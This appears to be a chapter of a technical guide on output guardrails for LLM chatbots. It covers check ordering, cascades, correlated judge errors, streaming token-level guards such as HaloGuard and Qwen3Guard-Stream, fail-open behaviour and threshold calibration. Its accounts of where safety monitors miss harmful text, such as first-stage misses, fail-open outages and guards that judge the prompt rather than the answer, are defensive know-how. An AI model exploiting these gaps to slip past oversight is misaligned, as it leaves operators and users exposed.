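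Running checks in sequence can save money, because an early flag makes the later checks unnecessary. The open-source toolkit Guardrails AI runs cheap, fixed checks first and stops if one fails. Otherwise, it runs the more expensive checks at the same time.

Stopping early makes sense if the application will block the reply anyway, but less so before a rewrite, because the model needs the full list of faults. If the shop's application had stopped at "60 days", the model might have corrected the number and kept the remark about the receipt, which would have required another rewrite.

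Checks that only pass or flag the text can safely run in parallel, but checks that edit it can interfere with each other. If one removes a swear word while another corrects a price, both starting from the original draft, whichever finishes last overwrites the other's edit. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* warns of this problem for input checks that change text and recommends running them in sequence.

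In *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, NVIDIA measured how much guardrails slow a company chatbot. An answer took 0.91 seconds on average without guardrails and 1.29 seconds with content moderation of both the request and the answer. Adding checks on the request for jailbreaks and off-topic questions raised the average to 1.44 seconds. The share of policy violations that the system caught rose from 75% to 98.9%. These figures are a better guide to delay than to how well output checks work, because NVIDIA sells the guard models and wrote the 215 test conversations, and only one of the four added checks reads the answer.

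A single check can be much faster. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard for requests and responses that takes a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check, excluding network time. Like ShieldGemma, the guard generates only one token, either "allow" or "block". *Protect* (2025) reports a median of 65 milliseconds for a text verdict. Its guard also writes an explanation, but the application acts on the verdict without waiting for it.

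### Sending only doubtful cases to a slow judge

A design that uses a cheap check first and an expensive one only when needed is known as a cascade. HaluGate's first stage, which skips requests that need no fact check, works on the same principle. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which describes a three-stage cascade for screening requests, gives a formula equivalent to this one for the average time per text:

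average time = t₁ + α₂t₂ + α₃t₃

Here t is the time each stage takes and α is the share of texts that reach it. In the shop's two-stage system, if 10% of replies go to the judge, the average time is 0.15 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.35 seconds per reply. Judging every reply would take at least 2 seconds per reply.

The delivery company DoorDash has documented a large cascade that screens messages between customers and delivery workers. It doesn't screen a model's answers, but chatbot developers face the same problem of cost and delay. According to Pereira, an engineer at the company, people send more than 4 million of these messages a day, and a call to an LLM takes 2 to 10 seconds.

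Pereira (2025), in *SafeChat*, describes two versions of DoorDash's message moderation system. In the first, a free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast LLM examined the rest, and a slower, more precise LLM received the 0.2% that still looked unsafe. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points, enough to train a small model to replace the first two stages. That model now handles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave about 8,000 a day for the remaining LLM. Most messages take under 300 milliseconds, but flagged ones can take 3 seconds.

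DoorDash reports that low- and medium-severity safety incidents fell by half after the launch. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company could have contributed.

The main weakness of a cascade is that anything the first stage wrongly clears never reaches the judge. DoorDash's small model passed abusive messages with abbreviations that the LLM might have understood. The company found the problem through complaints to its staff and retrained the small model. The shop could find such errors sooner by sending the judge a random sample of the replies that its classifiers pass.

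DoorDash also uses a cascade to check replies from the chatbot that answers delivery workers' questions. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a first check that compares the reply's meaning with passages from the company's help articles. If the two aren't similar enough, an LLM checks whether the articles support the reply, whether it fits the conversation and whether it follows company policy. DoorDash had tried a more sophisticated check on every reply, but it was too slow and expensive.

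The company says this guardrail cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%, but doesn't explain how it counted them. A similarity check is also a risky first stage for the shop. "You have 60 days to return your kettle" is very similar to a sentence on the returns page that gives 30 days, so the check could pass it without sending it to the LLM.

A cascade saves little time when the first model passes too many texts on to the second. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, put a small encoder in front of a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The F1 score was 65.0 when the encoder passed on 35% of responses and 70.2 when it passed on 58%. The encoder takes about 0.02 seconds per text, while YuFeng-XGuard, which also has 8 billion parameters, takes 0.051. With YuFeng-XGuard as the second stage, passing on 58% would take 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.051,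 or about 0.05 seconds on average, which is about as long as running YuFeng-XGuard alone on every response.

Cascades are better at cutting costs than at improving accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cascades that combine a cheap model, which returns only a score, with an LLM judge. On seven test sets, a cascade matched the best LLM judge at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost. But cascades gained little accuracy over the best single judge, because the cheap model and the LLM tended to be wrong about the same items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the cheap model's accuracy and the correlation between the two models' errors before building a cascade. A cascade won't help if the cheap model's accuracy is below 60%, and it can't improve accuracy much if the correlation is above 80%.

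### How the errors of several checks add up

Each extra check can stop more good replies. If each of the shop's five checks wrongly flags 2% of them, and the errors are independent, a good reply has a 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, chance of passing all five. The layer would then stop 9.6% of good replies. If all five checks made their mistakes on the same replies, the layer would stop only 2%.

In contrast, shared errors let more bad replies get past both checks. Suppose two checks look for the same fault and each misses 20% of bad replies. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they fail on the same replies, together they still miss 20%, and the second check adds only cost and false alarms. A check for a different fault doesn't reduce these misses either.

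Two language models are unlikely to make independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about entailment, the same task as in many grounding checks. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of them, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

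The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the nine are worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The correct answer to each question was the one that most of 100 people chose. People disagreed about many of the questions, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous text. But real replies also contain ambiguous claims, and a second judge would help least with those.

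Kohli's correlation also gives a more realistic estimate for the two checks. If their misses had a correlation of 0.39, about 10% of the bad replies (0.04 + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8) would get past both checks. Adding the second check would cut the misses by about half instead of four-fifths.

Two excellent models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more similar between accurate models and between models from the same developer. The shop would probably gain more by pairing its grounding verifier with a database lookup than with a second model, because the lookup fails for different reasons.

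A developer can reduce false alarms by blocking a reply only when both checks flag it. If each check wrongly flags 2% of good replies, and their errors are independent, together they would block only 0.04% of good replies. But a bad reply would then get through if either check missed it, so if each check misses 20% of bad replies, together they would miss 36%.

### What to do with a flagged reply

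The best response to a flag depends on the fault. The application can redact the faulty words, have a model rewrite the draft, or have the main model regenerate the reply with feedback about the fault. It can also replace the reply with a fixed message, add a warning, pass the conversation to a person, or release the reply and only log the flag.

| Fault | First action | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
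| Stray swear word | Redact it | Rewrite |
| Insult to the customer | Regenerate with feedback | Pass to a person |
| Hate or a threat | Fixed reply | Pass to a person |
| Stereotype | Regenerate with feedback | Fixed reply |
| Unequal treatment across many replies | Log only, for an audit | Change the model or its instructions |
| Claim that a source contradicts | Regenerate with the correct passage | Fixed reply with a link to the source |
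| Claim that no source supports | Search again, then remove it | Add a warning, or pass to a person if it is serious |
| Wrong tone but correct facts | Rewrite | Release if the fault is mild |

The last row is an exception because a slightly cold reply with the right returns period is more useful to the customer than a refusal. A reply with the wrong returns period should never go out just because the model failed to correct it.

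Severity matters as well as the type of fault. DoorDash has its LLM score each message for profanity, threats and sexual content instead of asking whether it is safe, so that the system can treat swearing and threats differently. It censors a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, but blocks an insult entirely. After a threat, it also offers the affected person a free cancellation.

Logging without acting is also a good way to introduce a new check. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that records what the guardrail finds without blocking anything, so developers can correct the guardrail's settings before customers notice mistakes. Databricks, a data platform, offers a similar dry run. In LiteLLM, which routes requests to language models, a logging-only check runs after the model has finished and doesn't delay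 the answer. DoorDash first screened phone calls this way, and people reviewed the flagged calls until the results were reliable.

### Why a rewrite needs a second check and a limit

A correction can introduce a new fault, like the store credit that the model invented in the kettle example. Automatic deletion can remove a banned word but leave a useless reply. In an example from Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, a filter removes "damn" from "damn you!" and leaves "you!".

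A rough calculation shows the value of checking each rewrite. Suppose the layer flags 1,000 bad replies, a rewrite succeeds 80% of the time, and the check catches 80% of the bad rewrites and never flags a good one. If the application didn't check the rewrites, it would send customers 200 bad replies. If it checked each one and allowed up to three attempts, it would send about 948 good replies and 47 bad ones, and use the fixed reply for the other 4 or 5.

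The first attempt produces most of the good replies (800), while the third adds only about 20 good replies and 1 bad one. If the model keeps making the same mistake, later attempts will be even less useful. Without a limit on attempts, the application could also keep retrying while the customer waits.

AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a limit of 2 to 5 rounds. After that, the application can send a default message or the best version with a warning. If that version gives the wrong returns period, a warning would be a poor choice, since the customer may still rely on the wrong period.

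Jia and colleagues suggest that DoorDash's support chatbot pass conversations with problem replies to human agents by default, because retries are slow and such replies are fairly rare. A small shop may have nobody available at night, so it would need a fixed reply that says when someone will answer.

### When the rules conflict

Two checks can require incompatible changes. Suppose the shop's style guide requires every refusal to include an alternative, but the returns page doesn't offer one. If the model invents an offer of store credit, the grounding verifier flags the reply. If the model then removes the offer, the tone check flags the reply instead. The model could alternate between these two versions until it reaches the limit on attempts.

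The shop can prevent this by ranking its rules, with accuracy above warmth, and including that ranking in its rewrite instructions. It could also change the style rule to require an alternative only if the shop's pages mention one.

Toolkits usually rank actions or results instead of rules. In Guardrails AI, raising an error comes first, followed by withholding the text, asking the model again and, last, applying automatic fixes. For example, the word list may be set to withhold any reply with a swear word, and the grounding verifier to ask again. If a reply fails both checks, the customer gets nothing, even though one new attempt might have fixed both faults. Withholding is therefore best kept for faults that no rewrite should try to repair, such as a threat.

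### How three toolkits express a layer

In NeMo Guardrails, the developer lists the output checks by name in a configuration file, and one extra setting makes them run in parallel. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* gives an example where a blocked request gets the reply "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." The developer can also request a log of which checks ran and whether each one stopped the request, which helps trace false alarms.

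NeMo Guardrails can also run the input guard while the main model writes its answer. The model doesn't have to wait for the guard, but the developer pays for answers to requests that the guard then rejects. The output checks still run after the model has finished.

Guardrails AI attaches an action to each check. *Error and Remediation*, part of its documentation, lists seven actions, including logging the failure, withholding the text, fixing it and asking the model again. Another fixes the text, checks it again and asks the model again only if the fixed version fails. For complicated applications, the documentation recommends raising an error so that the developer's own code can handle the failure.

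Amazon's service leaves more to the developer. Its Automated Reasoning checks translate a reply into formal logic and compare it with stored rules. They return findings but never block anything, so the application has to act on the worst finding.

One of these findings means that a reply is correct only under some conditions. AWS recommends adding the missing conditions or asking the user which ones apply. This could help the hotel guest whose discounted booking couldn't be refunded.

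### When a check doesn't answer

Checks can time out or crash, so the developer has to choose whether the system then releases the unchecked reply (fail-open) or holds it back (fail-closed). Penserai, which makes a gateway for AI applications, provides a setting for this choice.

If each of the shop's five checks times out once in 1,000 replies, independently, about 1 reply in 200 will lack at least one verdict. A fail-closed layer sends those customers a fixed message instead, even though most of the replies were good. A fail-open layer sends the replies on time, but a few may be wrong or rude.

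Azure's content filter fails open, according to Microsoft's documentation. If the filter is down or too slow, the service sends the answer unfiltered and adds an error marker to the data. The user won't see the marker, so an application that needs every answer checked has to look for it and withhold the unfiltered answer.

A configuration mistake can be even harder to notice than a timeout. If a developer forgets to tag the text that Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks should examine, some types of request succeed without running the checks or raising an error. The only sign is a usage count of 0 in the response, so AWS tells developers to check that count.

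The shop can use different settings for different checks. It could release a reply if the tone classifier times out, since a cold reply does little harm, but hold back a reply about prices or returns if the grounding verifier times out. With a backup check, it could safely release more of the replies it would otherwise hold back. DoorDash's system switches to a slower outside moderation service when the company's own servers fail, so screening continues.

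A backup from the same provider could fail at the same time as the original. If all the shop's checks depend on one company's servers, an outage would either stop a fail-closed assistant from answering or leave a fail-open one with no guardrails. The shop can find out which would happen before launch by switching off each check in turn, then all of them together, and sending the assistant a few test questions each time.

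## How is an answer checked while it is being streamed?

Every arrangement in the previous section holds a reply back until the checks finish. Most chatbots instead stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes 6 seconds to write, but the customer can start reading almost at once. A guardrail that checks the finished answer either makes the customer wait those 6 seconds or returns its result after they have read the text.

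Developers can check the answer in chunks instead, or score every token. The times below leave out the check itself.

| Method | First words appear after | What the customer may see before a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 6 seconds | Nothing |
| Hold each 50-token chunk until it passes | 1 second | Earlier chunks |
| Show each chunk, then check it | Almost no time | The faulty chunk and earlier ones |
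| Show and score every token | Almost no time | Everything up to the stop |

### Checking in chunks

According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's guardrail holds each chunk by default until the check finishes. In its asynchronous mode, it shows chunks immediately and blocks the rest of the answer if it finds a fault. This mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the words may already be on the screen.

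By default, NeMo Guardrails shows text to the user before checking it, though developers can change this. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists a default chunk size of 200 tokens, with 50 tokens carried over to the next chunk for context. The faulty kettle reply that began "You have 60 days" is about 20 tokens long, so the customer would receive all of it before the check began.

Smaller chunks reduce the delay or the exposure, but they need more checks, and a fault is more likely to be split across two chunks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a default of one check every 50 characters for Amazon's agents. The guardrail could reread the whole answer so far with each new chunk, but for a 320-token answer in 32-token chunks, it would read 1,760 tokens over ten checks.

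Guards trained on complete answers also make more mistakes on fragments. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with 7 billion parameters on complete answers, then had it judge each answer again after every token. Its F1, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, fell from 92.8 to 78.6. The main problem in this test was false alarms, although the researchers warn that such classifiers stop harmful answers too late. The classifier still caught 98% of harmful answers but also flagged 37% of harmless ones. When they trained a version to score individual tokens, its F1 was 97.5.

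### Scoring every token

A streaming guard is a model that scores an answer token by token while the main model writes it. It keeps its internal state between tokens, so it doesn't have to reread the answer. In Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream, a small classifier attached to the final layer labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe.

To train such a guard, developers need to know where in each answer the harm begins. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe how they found that point automatically:

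1. They cut a harmful answer off after each token and had several models write different endings.
2. The ordinary Qwen3Guard judged the completed versions. If it found at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
3. An LLM judge read only the text up to that token and decided whether it was already unsafe. This step removed harmless openings that models merely tended to continue badly.
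4. The first token to pass both tests marked the start of the harm. That token and all later ones received the answer's original label, and earlier tokens counted as safe.

In about 86% of 813 test answers, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had chosen. Judging early makes the streaming guard somewhat less accurate. On English answers, its 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the Qwen3Guard model of the same size that reads complete answers.

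Qwen3Guard-Stream acts only when it flags two tokens in a row, because a guard that acts on a single flag could make a mistake at every token. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, counts an answer as unsafe if a guard triggers at any point. If a guard wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would stop 26% of harmless 300-token answers (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Requiring two flags in a row would cut this to about 0.03%. In practice, scores for neighboring tokens tend to rise together, so the benefit would be smaller.

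### HaloGuard's stopping rule

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a much smaller streaming guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, from the company Astroware AI. After each token, it gives the probability p that the answer so far is unsafe. It stops the answer at the first token t that meets either of these conditions:

p(t) ≥ 0.975, or both p(t − 1) ≥ 0.70 and p(t) ≥ 0.70

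Suppose the first five scores are 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.81.

| Token | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.72 | Continue, because the score before it was only 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.75 | Continue, because the score before it was only 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.81 | Stop, because the last two scores are both at least 0.70 |

A single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the answer at the second token, where the score may have spiked only briefly. The 0.975 condition covers very short answers. If a user asks whether a dangerous dose is safe and the assistant replies "Yes", there may be no second token to confirm the first token's score.

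Li and colleagues instead stop the answer once the guard has flagged k tokens, whether or not they are consecutive. With k set to 2 and a threshold of 0.70, this rule would stop this example at the fourth token. In their tests, raising k increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service. Since isolated flags add up, the rule is more likely to stop a long harmless answer than a short one.

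### A guard that judged the question instead of the answer

Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard on 478,532 answers, then tested whether its decisions depended on what an answer said. The test used 332 matched pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, with one answer that was harmless and one that became harmful partway through. For example, two answers about mixing cleaning products might both begin with a safety warning, but only one goes on to explain how to make a toxic gas. The guard had to stop the harmful answer and let the harmless one finish.

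The guard got only 13.9% of the pairs right by stopping the harmful answer and letting the harmless one through. It stopped both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, and it never stopped only the harmless one. Because the two answers in a pair share a prompt, this pattern suggests that the guard based its decisions mostly on the prompt. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

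The training data had made this shortcut possible. Of its 144,721 harmful answers, 98% were harmful from the first token, because models that comply with a harmful request tend to do so immediately. The guard could therefore do fairly well by recognizing dangerous-sounding questions, and it had few examples of an answer changing from safe to harmful.

When the researchers relabeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe, the false alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. For the second training phase, they instead wrote 106,043 answers based on the guard's mistakes. They paired each harmless answer with a harmful one that had the same prompt and similar wording and length, so the guard had to learn from the difference between them. About half of the harmful answers began with safe text. The researchers generated the safe and harmful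 parts separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began.

The harmless and harmful answers in each matched pair also had to come from the same model. In an early attempt, different models wrote them, and the guard's score on the pairs jumped from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on public tests rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned to recognize the two models' writing styles.

A guard trained further on the new answers did worse on the public tests than the original, so the researchers averaged the two models' weights. The averaged guard raised the mean F1 on six English test sets from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false alarms from 1,465 to 912. But averaging also lost some of the benefit of retraining. In an earlier round, the averaged guard caught 47.6% of the harm that began partway through answers, compared with 72.6% for the retrained guard alone. Lenin and colleagues don't report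 how many matched pairs the released guard gets right.

Li and colleagues' guard stopped harmful answers after only 18% of their tokens on average. It could not have scored 97.5 by judging prompts alone, because 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless answers in the data were responses to harmful prompts. Nearly all the harmful answers were too, however, so the guard may have stopped early partly because of the prompt.

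### How much do HaloGuard's results prove?

Astroware AI ran HaloGuard's tests and chose the stopping thresholds on the same six test sets, which could make the results look better than they are. When the researchers chose the thresholds on half of each set and tested on the other half, the F1 was 83.3, so the overlap made little difference.

The larger concern is that HaloGuard's developers wrote the second phase's answers partly to correct mistakes on those test sets. They blocked copies of the test answers, but the new training data still targeted the model's weak points on the tests. The split-half check doesn't correct for this, and HaloGuard may do worse on a shop's own answers. Its lead over the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which averaged 81.0, is only 2.6 points and might disappear in an independent test.

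Across all six sets, HaloGuard missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones. It also treats a rude answer as safe if it doesn't help anyone do harm, so it would probably allow "only an idiot loses a receipt". Qwen3Guard's policy covers insults, so it is a better choice for a shop that wants to block them.

Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one H100 graphics processor checks 64 answers at once. This figure measures capacity rather than delay, because each step takes 23.7 milliseconds and scores one token from each answer. The guard can therefore keep up with a model that writes up to about 42 tokens a second in each answer. If the model wrote 100 a second, a guard that scored one token per step would fall further and further behind, and the application would have to slow the display or show unchecked text.

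### What the customer sees when an answer stops

Even when a guard keeps up with the stream, users usually see some harmful text, because it is already on the screen by the time the guard stops the answer. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short buffer of text in applications where this is unacceptable.

A buffer also gives the model time to correct itself. Zhao and colleagues held back 40 tokens and had Qwen3Guard-Stream check the answer as the model wrote it. After a flag, the model went back and tried again, up to five times. The share of answers that an LLM judge considered safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries added 70 tokens to the wait on average, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second, and the buffer would add another 0.8 seconds. Nearly all the test prompts were attempts to get harmful answers, so ordinary customers should face far fewer retries.

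Without a buffer, the application has to withdraw text that the customer may have already read. The safety classifiers on recent Claude models can stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text. The developer still pays for the tokens already streamed. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, refusals will continue unless the application also removes or rephrases the message that triggered the first one, or clears the conversation. If it clears everything, a customer could see a partial answer disappear and then find that the assistant can no longer refer to earlier messages.

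Anthropic recommends that developers write their own message for such cases. An apology may be enough for a rude reply. But if a customer has already read "You have 60 days", deleting the sentence doesn't correct their belief, so the message should say that the information was wrong and give the right period.

The application can also have another model continue from the partial text. On Anthropic's platform, the second model writes to the same stream and the earlier text stays valid, so the customer may hardly notice the change. This works well if the classifier stopped the answer before it said anything harmful, but not for the kettle reply, where the second model would build on the mistaken "You have 60 days". Anthropic's classifiers wouldn't catch that mistake anyway, because they mainly look for dangerous content, such as help with cyberattacks.

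### Facts, bias and tone in a fragment

An insult is often recognizable within a few words, but a factual claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. "You have 60 days" is wrong by itself, but the sentence could continue "if you bought the kettle through our gift service". The assistant might also write "Some websites list 60 days, but our limit is 30", and a guard that cut off the stream at "60 days" would block a correct and useful answer.

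Bias is also hard to judge from a partial answer, because an assistant may state a stereotype in order to reject it. For tone, a guard can stop a banned phrase such as "No worries!" immediately, but it can't detect that a reply lacks sympathy until the reply is finished. It also has to wait until the end to detect missing information, such as the rule that discounted hotel bookings are not refundable.

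Some researchers have built fact checks that work during streaming. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses a probe to score each token for signs of an invented entity. On long answers by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. An application can use the scores to make the assistant decline to answer when the risk gets too high, but according to the paper, practical use needs further work.

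The best stopping rule for facts may differ from the one for harm. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that the first token of an invented passage is much easier to detect than later ones, probably because once a model has written the first syllable of a wrong name, the rest follows naturally. A guard that stops an answer only after two high scores in a row could therefore miss an invented passage in which only the first token scores high.

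Errors in long reasoning can develop more gradually, because an early mistake can affect later steps. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore judge each step and keep a running score for all the reasoning so far.

A shop that rents its model usually can't use a probe, but it can check facts one sentence at a time. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-token sentence takes 0.4 seconds to write, and the shop's grounding verifier takes another 0.15 seconds to check it. The first sentence would appear after 0.55 seconds, and the verifier could check each later sentence while the model wrote the next. The verifier would also need the earlier sentences to resolve phrases like "after that". For replies as short as the kettle answer, the shop gains almost nothing by streaming and can hold the whole reply until every check has finished.

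## How often do guardrails err, and where should the threshold be set?

Suppose an assistant writes a million answers, of which 1,000 are toxic. A guard model catches 90% of the toxic answers and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones. It flags 900 toxic answers and 19,980 acceptable ones, so only 4.3% of its 20,880 flags are correct.

Most of the flags are wrong because toxic answers are so rare. The same guard would look much better with a more common fault.

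| Faulty answers in a million | Flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,088 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 20,880 | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 28,800 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 108,000 | 83% |

A 2% false alarm rate may therefore be fine for unsupported claims but far too high for hate speech. In the first example, the rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be right.

### What each error costs

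Even if most flags are wrong, the guard may be worth having, because a miss can do much more damage than a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general rule for such decisions. If correct verdicts cost nothing, a guardrail should block an answer when

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

If an answer is faulty with probability p, blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c_FA and releasing it has an expected loss of p × c_miss, where c_FA is the loss from a false alarm and c_miss is the loss from a miss. The threshold is the value of p at which the two expected losses are equal.

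Suppose a needless block sends a shop's customer to a member of staff, which costs $3, and a reply that gives the wrong returns period costs the shop $60. The shop should then block any reply whose probability of being wrong is above 3/(3 + 60), or about 0.048, which includes a reply that is 95% likely to be fine. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can reasonably refuse a large card payment even if it is probably legitimate.

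The threshold depends on the fault and on what the application does about it. If a flag leads to a rewrite that costs 30 cents, the threshold for flagging a wrong returns period falls to 0.005. If a slightly cold reply does only $3 of damage, the shop should block it only when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.5. Some guards vary the threshold. *PGuard* (2026) describes a streaming guard from Alibaba that has separate thresholds for questions and answers and for each category of risk.

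If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the guard in the first example does more harm than good. Without it, the 1,000 toxic answers do as much harm as 20,000 false alarms. With it, the 100 missed answers do as much harm as 2,000 false alarms, and the 19,980 actual false alarms bring the total to 21,980. The guard would do more good than harm if its false alarm rate fell below 1.8% and it still caught 90% of the toxic answers.

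Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1, but F1 doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which tests models used to decide when software may act without human review, calls that threshold "wrong by construction" wherever a wrong action is worse than a review.

### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

The cost rule works only if the guard's score is a real probability. A guard is well calibrated if about 5% of the answers it scores at 0.05 are faulty, about 20% of those it scores at 0.2, and so on.

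*Confidence Is Not a Promise* shows that the cost rule can set a poor threshold when a model is badly calibrated. One test counted a wrong automatic action as equal to ten reviews. For Jev, a well-calibrated commercial model, the rule's threshold led to an average cost of 0.248 reviews per item, slightly more than the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to labeled data. For Laya, a poorly calibrated model, the rule's threshold led to a cost of 0.99, which fell to 0.79 after Laya's scores were rescaled.

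The usual measure of how well a guard's confidence matches its accuracy is expected calibration error. A program groups the guard's verdicts by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that are right. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a guard is 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 75 are right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

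### Models that fail in opposite directions

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures false alarms, misses and calibration on the same items for a range of models. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven public collections, half harmful and half harmless. The items include questions with answers, users' requests, descriptions of immoral acts and statements about minority groups. Each general model had to decide whether to flag each item, and state its confidence. Hu also ran four guard models on six of the collections, leaving out the one on morality because they were not built to judge it.

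| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Aegis, 7B (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard, 7B (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
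| ShieldGemma, 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% |

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a guardrail blocks too much or too little. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, so a company that used it would block most of its good replies. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, so a company that used it would release many of its bad replies.

The six open general models and the four guards are all about two years old or more, and current models may do much better. GPT-5.4 mini, the newest model in the table, still missed nearly a fifth of the harmful items.

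Llama's extreme result was also due in large part to the prompt, in which option A meant "flag" and option B meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest's harmless but alarming requests fell from 97% to 33%. For Gemma and OLMo, the swap sometimes reversed which kind of error was more common. A developer who uses a general model as a judge should therefore test the application's exact prompt with both letter assignments.

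All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models, which averaged 32.9% on the same six collections. But Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harmful content than the general models, which missed 18.2% on average. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses fall outside what it was designed to catch. WildGuard and Aegis missed less than the general models' average, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the collections.

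At these error rates, no model in the table would be worth using on the million answers in the first example. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, releasing everything does as much harm as 0.02 false alarms per answer. Using ShieldGemma, the best of the models by this measure, would do as much harm as 0.048. But the benchmark contains many harmless items that are hard to judge, so false alarm rates on ordinary answers about kettles should be much lower. The calculation is a reason to measure those rates before switching on a guard that blocks answers.

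### Correcting overconfident scores

All six of Hu's open general models were overconfident. A simple correction called temperature scaling divides the model's raw score z by a number T, the temperature, before converting it into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 moves every score closer to 0.5. Hu found the best T for each model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. It ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and the correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral's error, for example, fell from 19.8 to 3.5 percentage points.

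Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it doesn't change any verdict at that threshold, but it can at the cost rule's threshold of 0.048. With OLMo's temperature, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.15, so the shop should block a reply that had seemed safe to release.

Guard models need the same check. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared the calibration of their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with that of 12 others on seven test sets. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text, measures how well it can restore them given the label "safe" and given the label "unsafe", and chooses the label that fits better. Its average calibration error was 8.8 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for Llama Guard 3, 10.9 for WildGuard, 12.7 for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

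These averages are poor predictors of how a guard will do on a particular application's answers. Llama Guard 3 had an error of 2.5 points on one set of answers and 26.6 on another. Hu's results also reverse the order of two of the guards, with an error of 9.2 points for WildGuard and 15.5 for Llama Guard 3. A developer has to measure calibration on the assistant's own answers.

Guards that write out their reasoning are harder to correct because their scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1. If acceptable and forbidden answers both score 1, no threshold can separate them. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that returned only a label had a calibration error of 4.3 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5.

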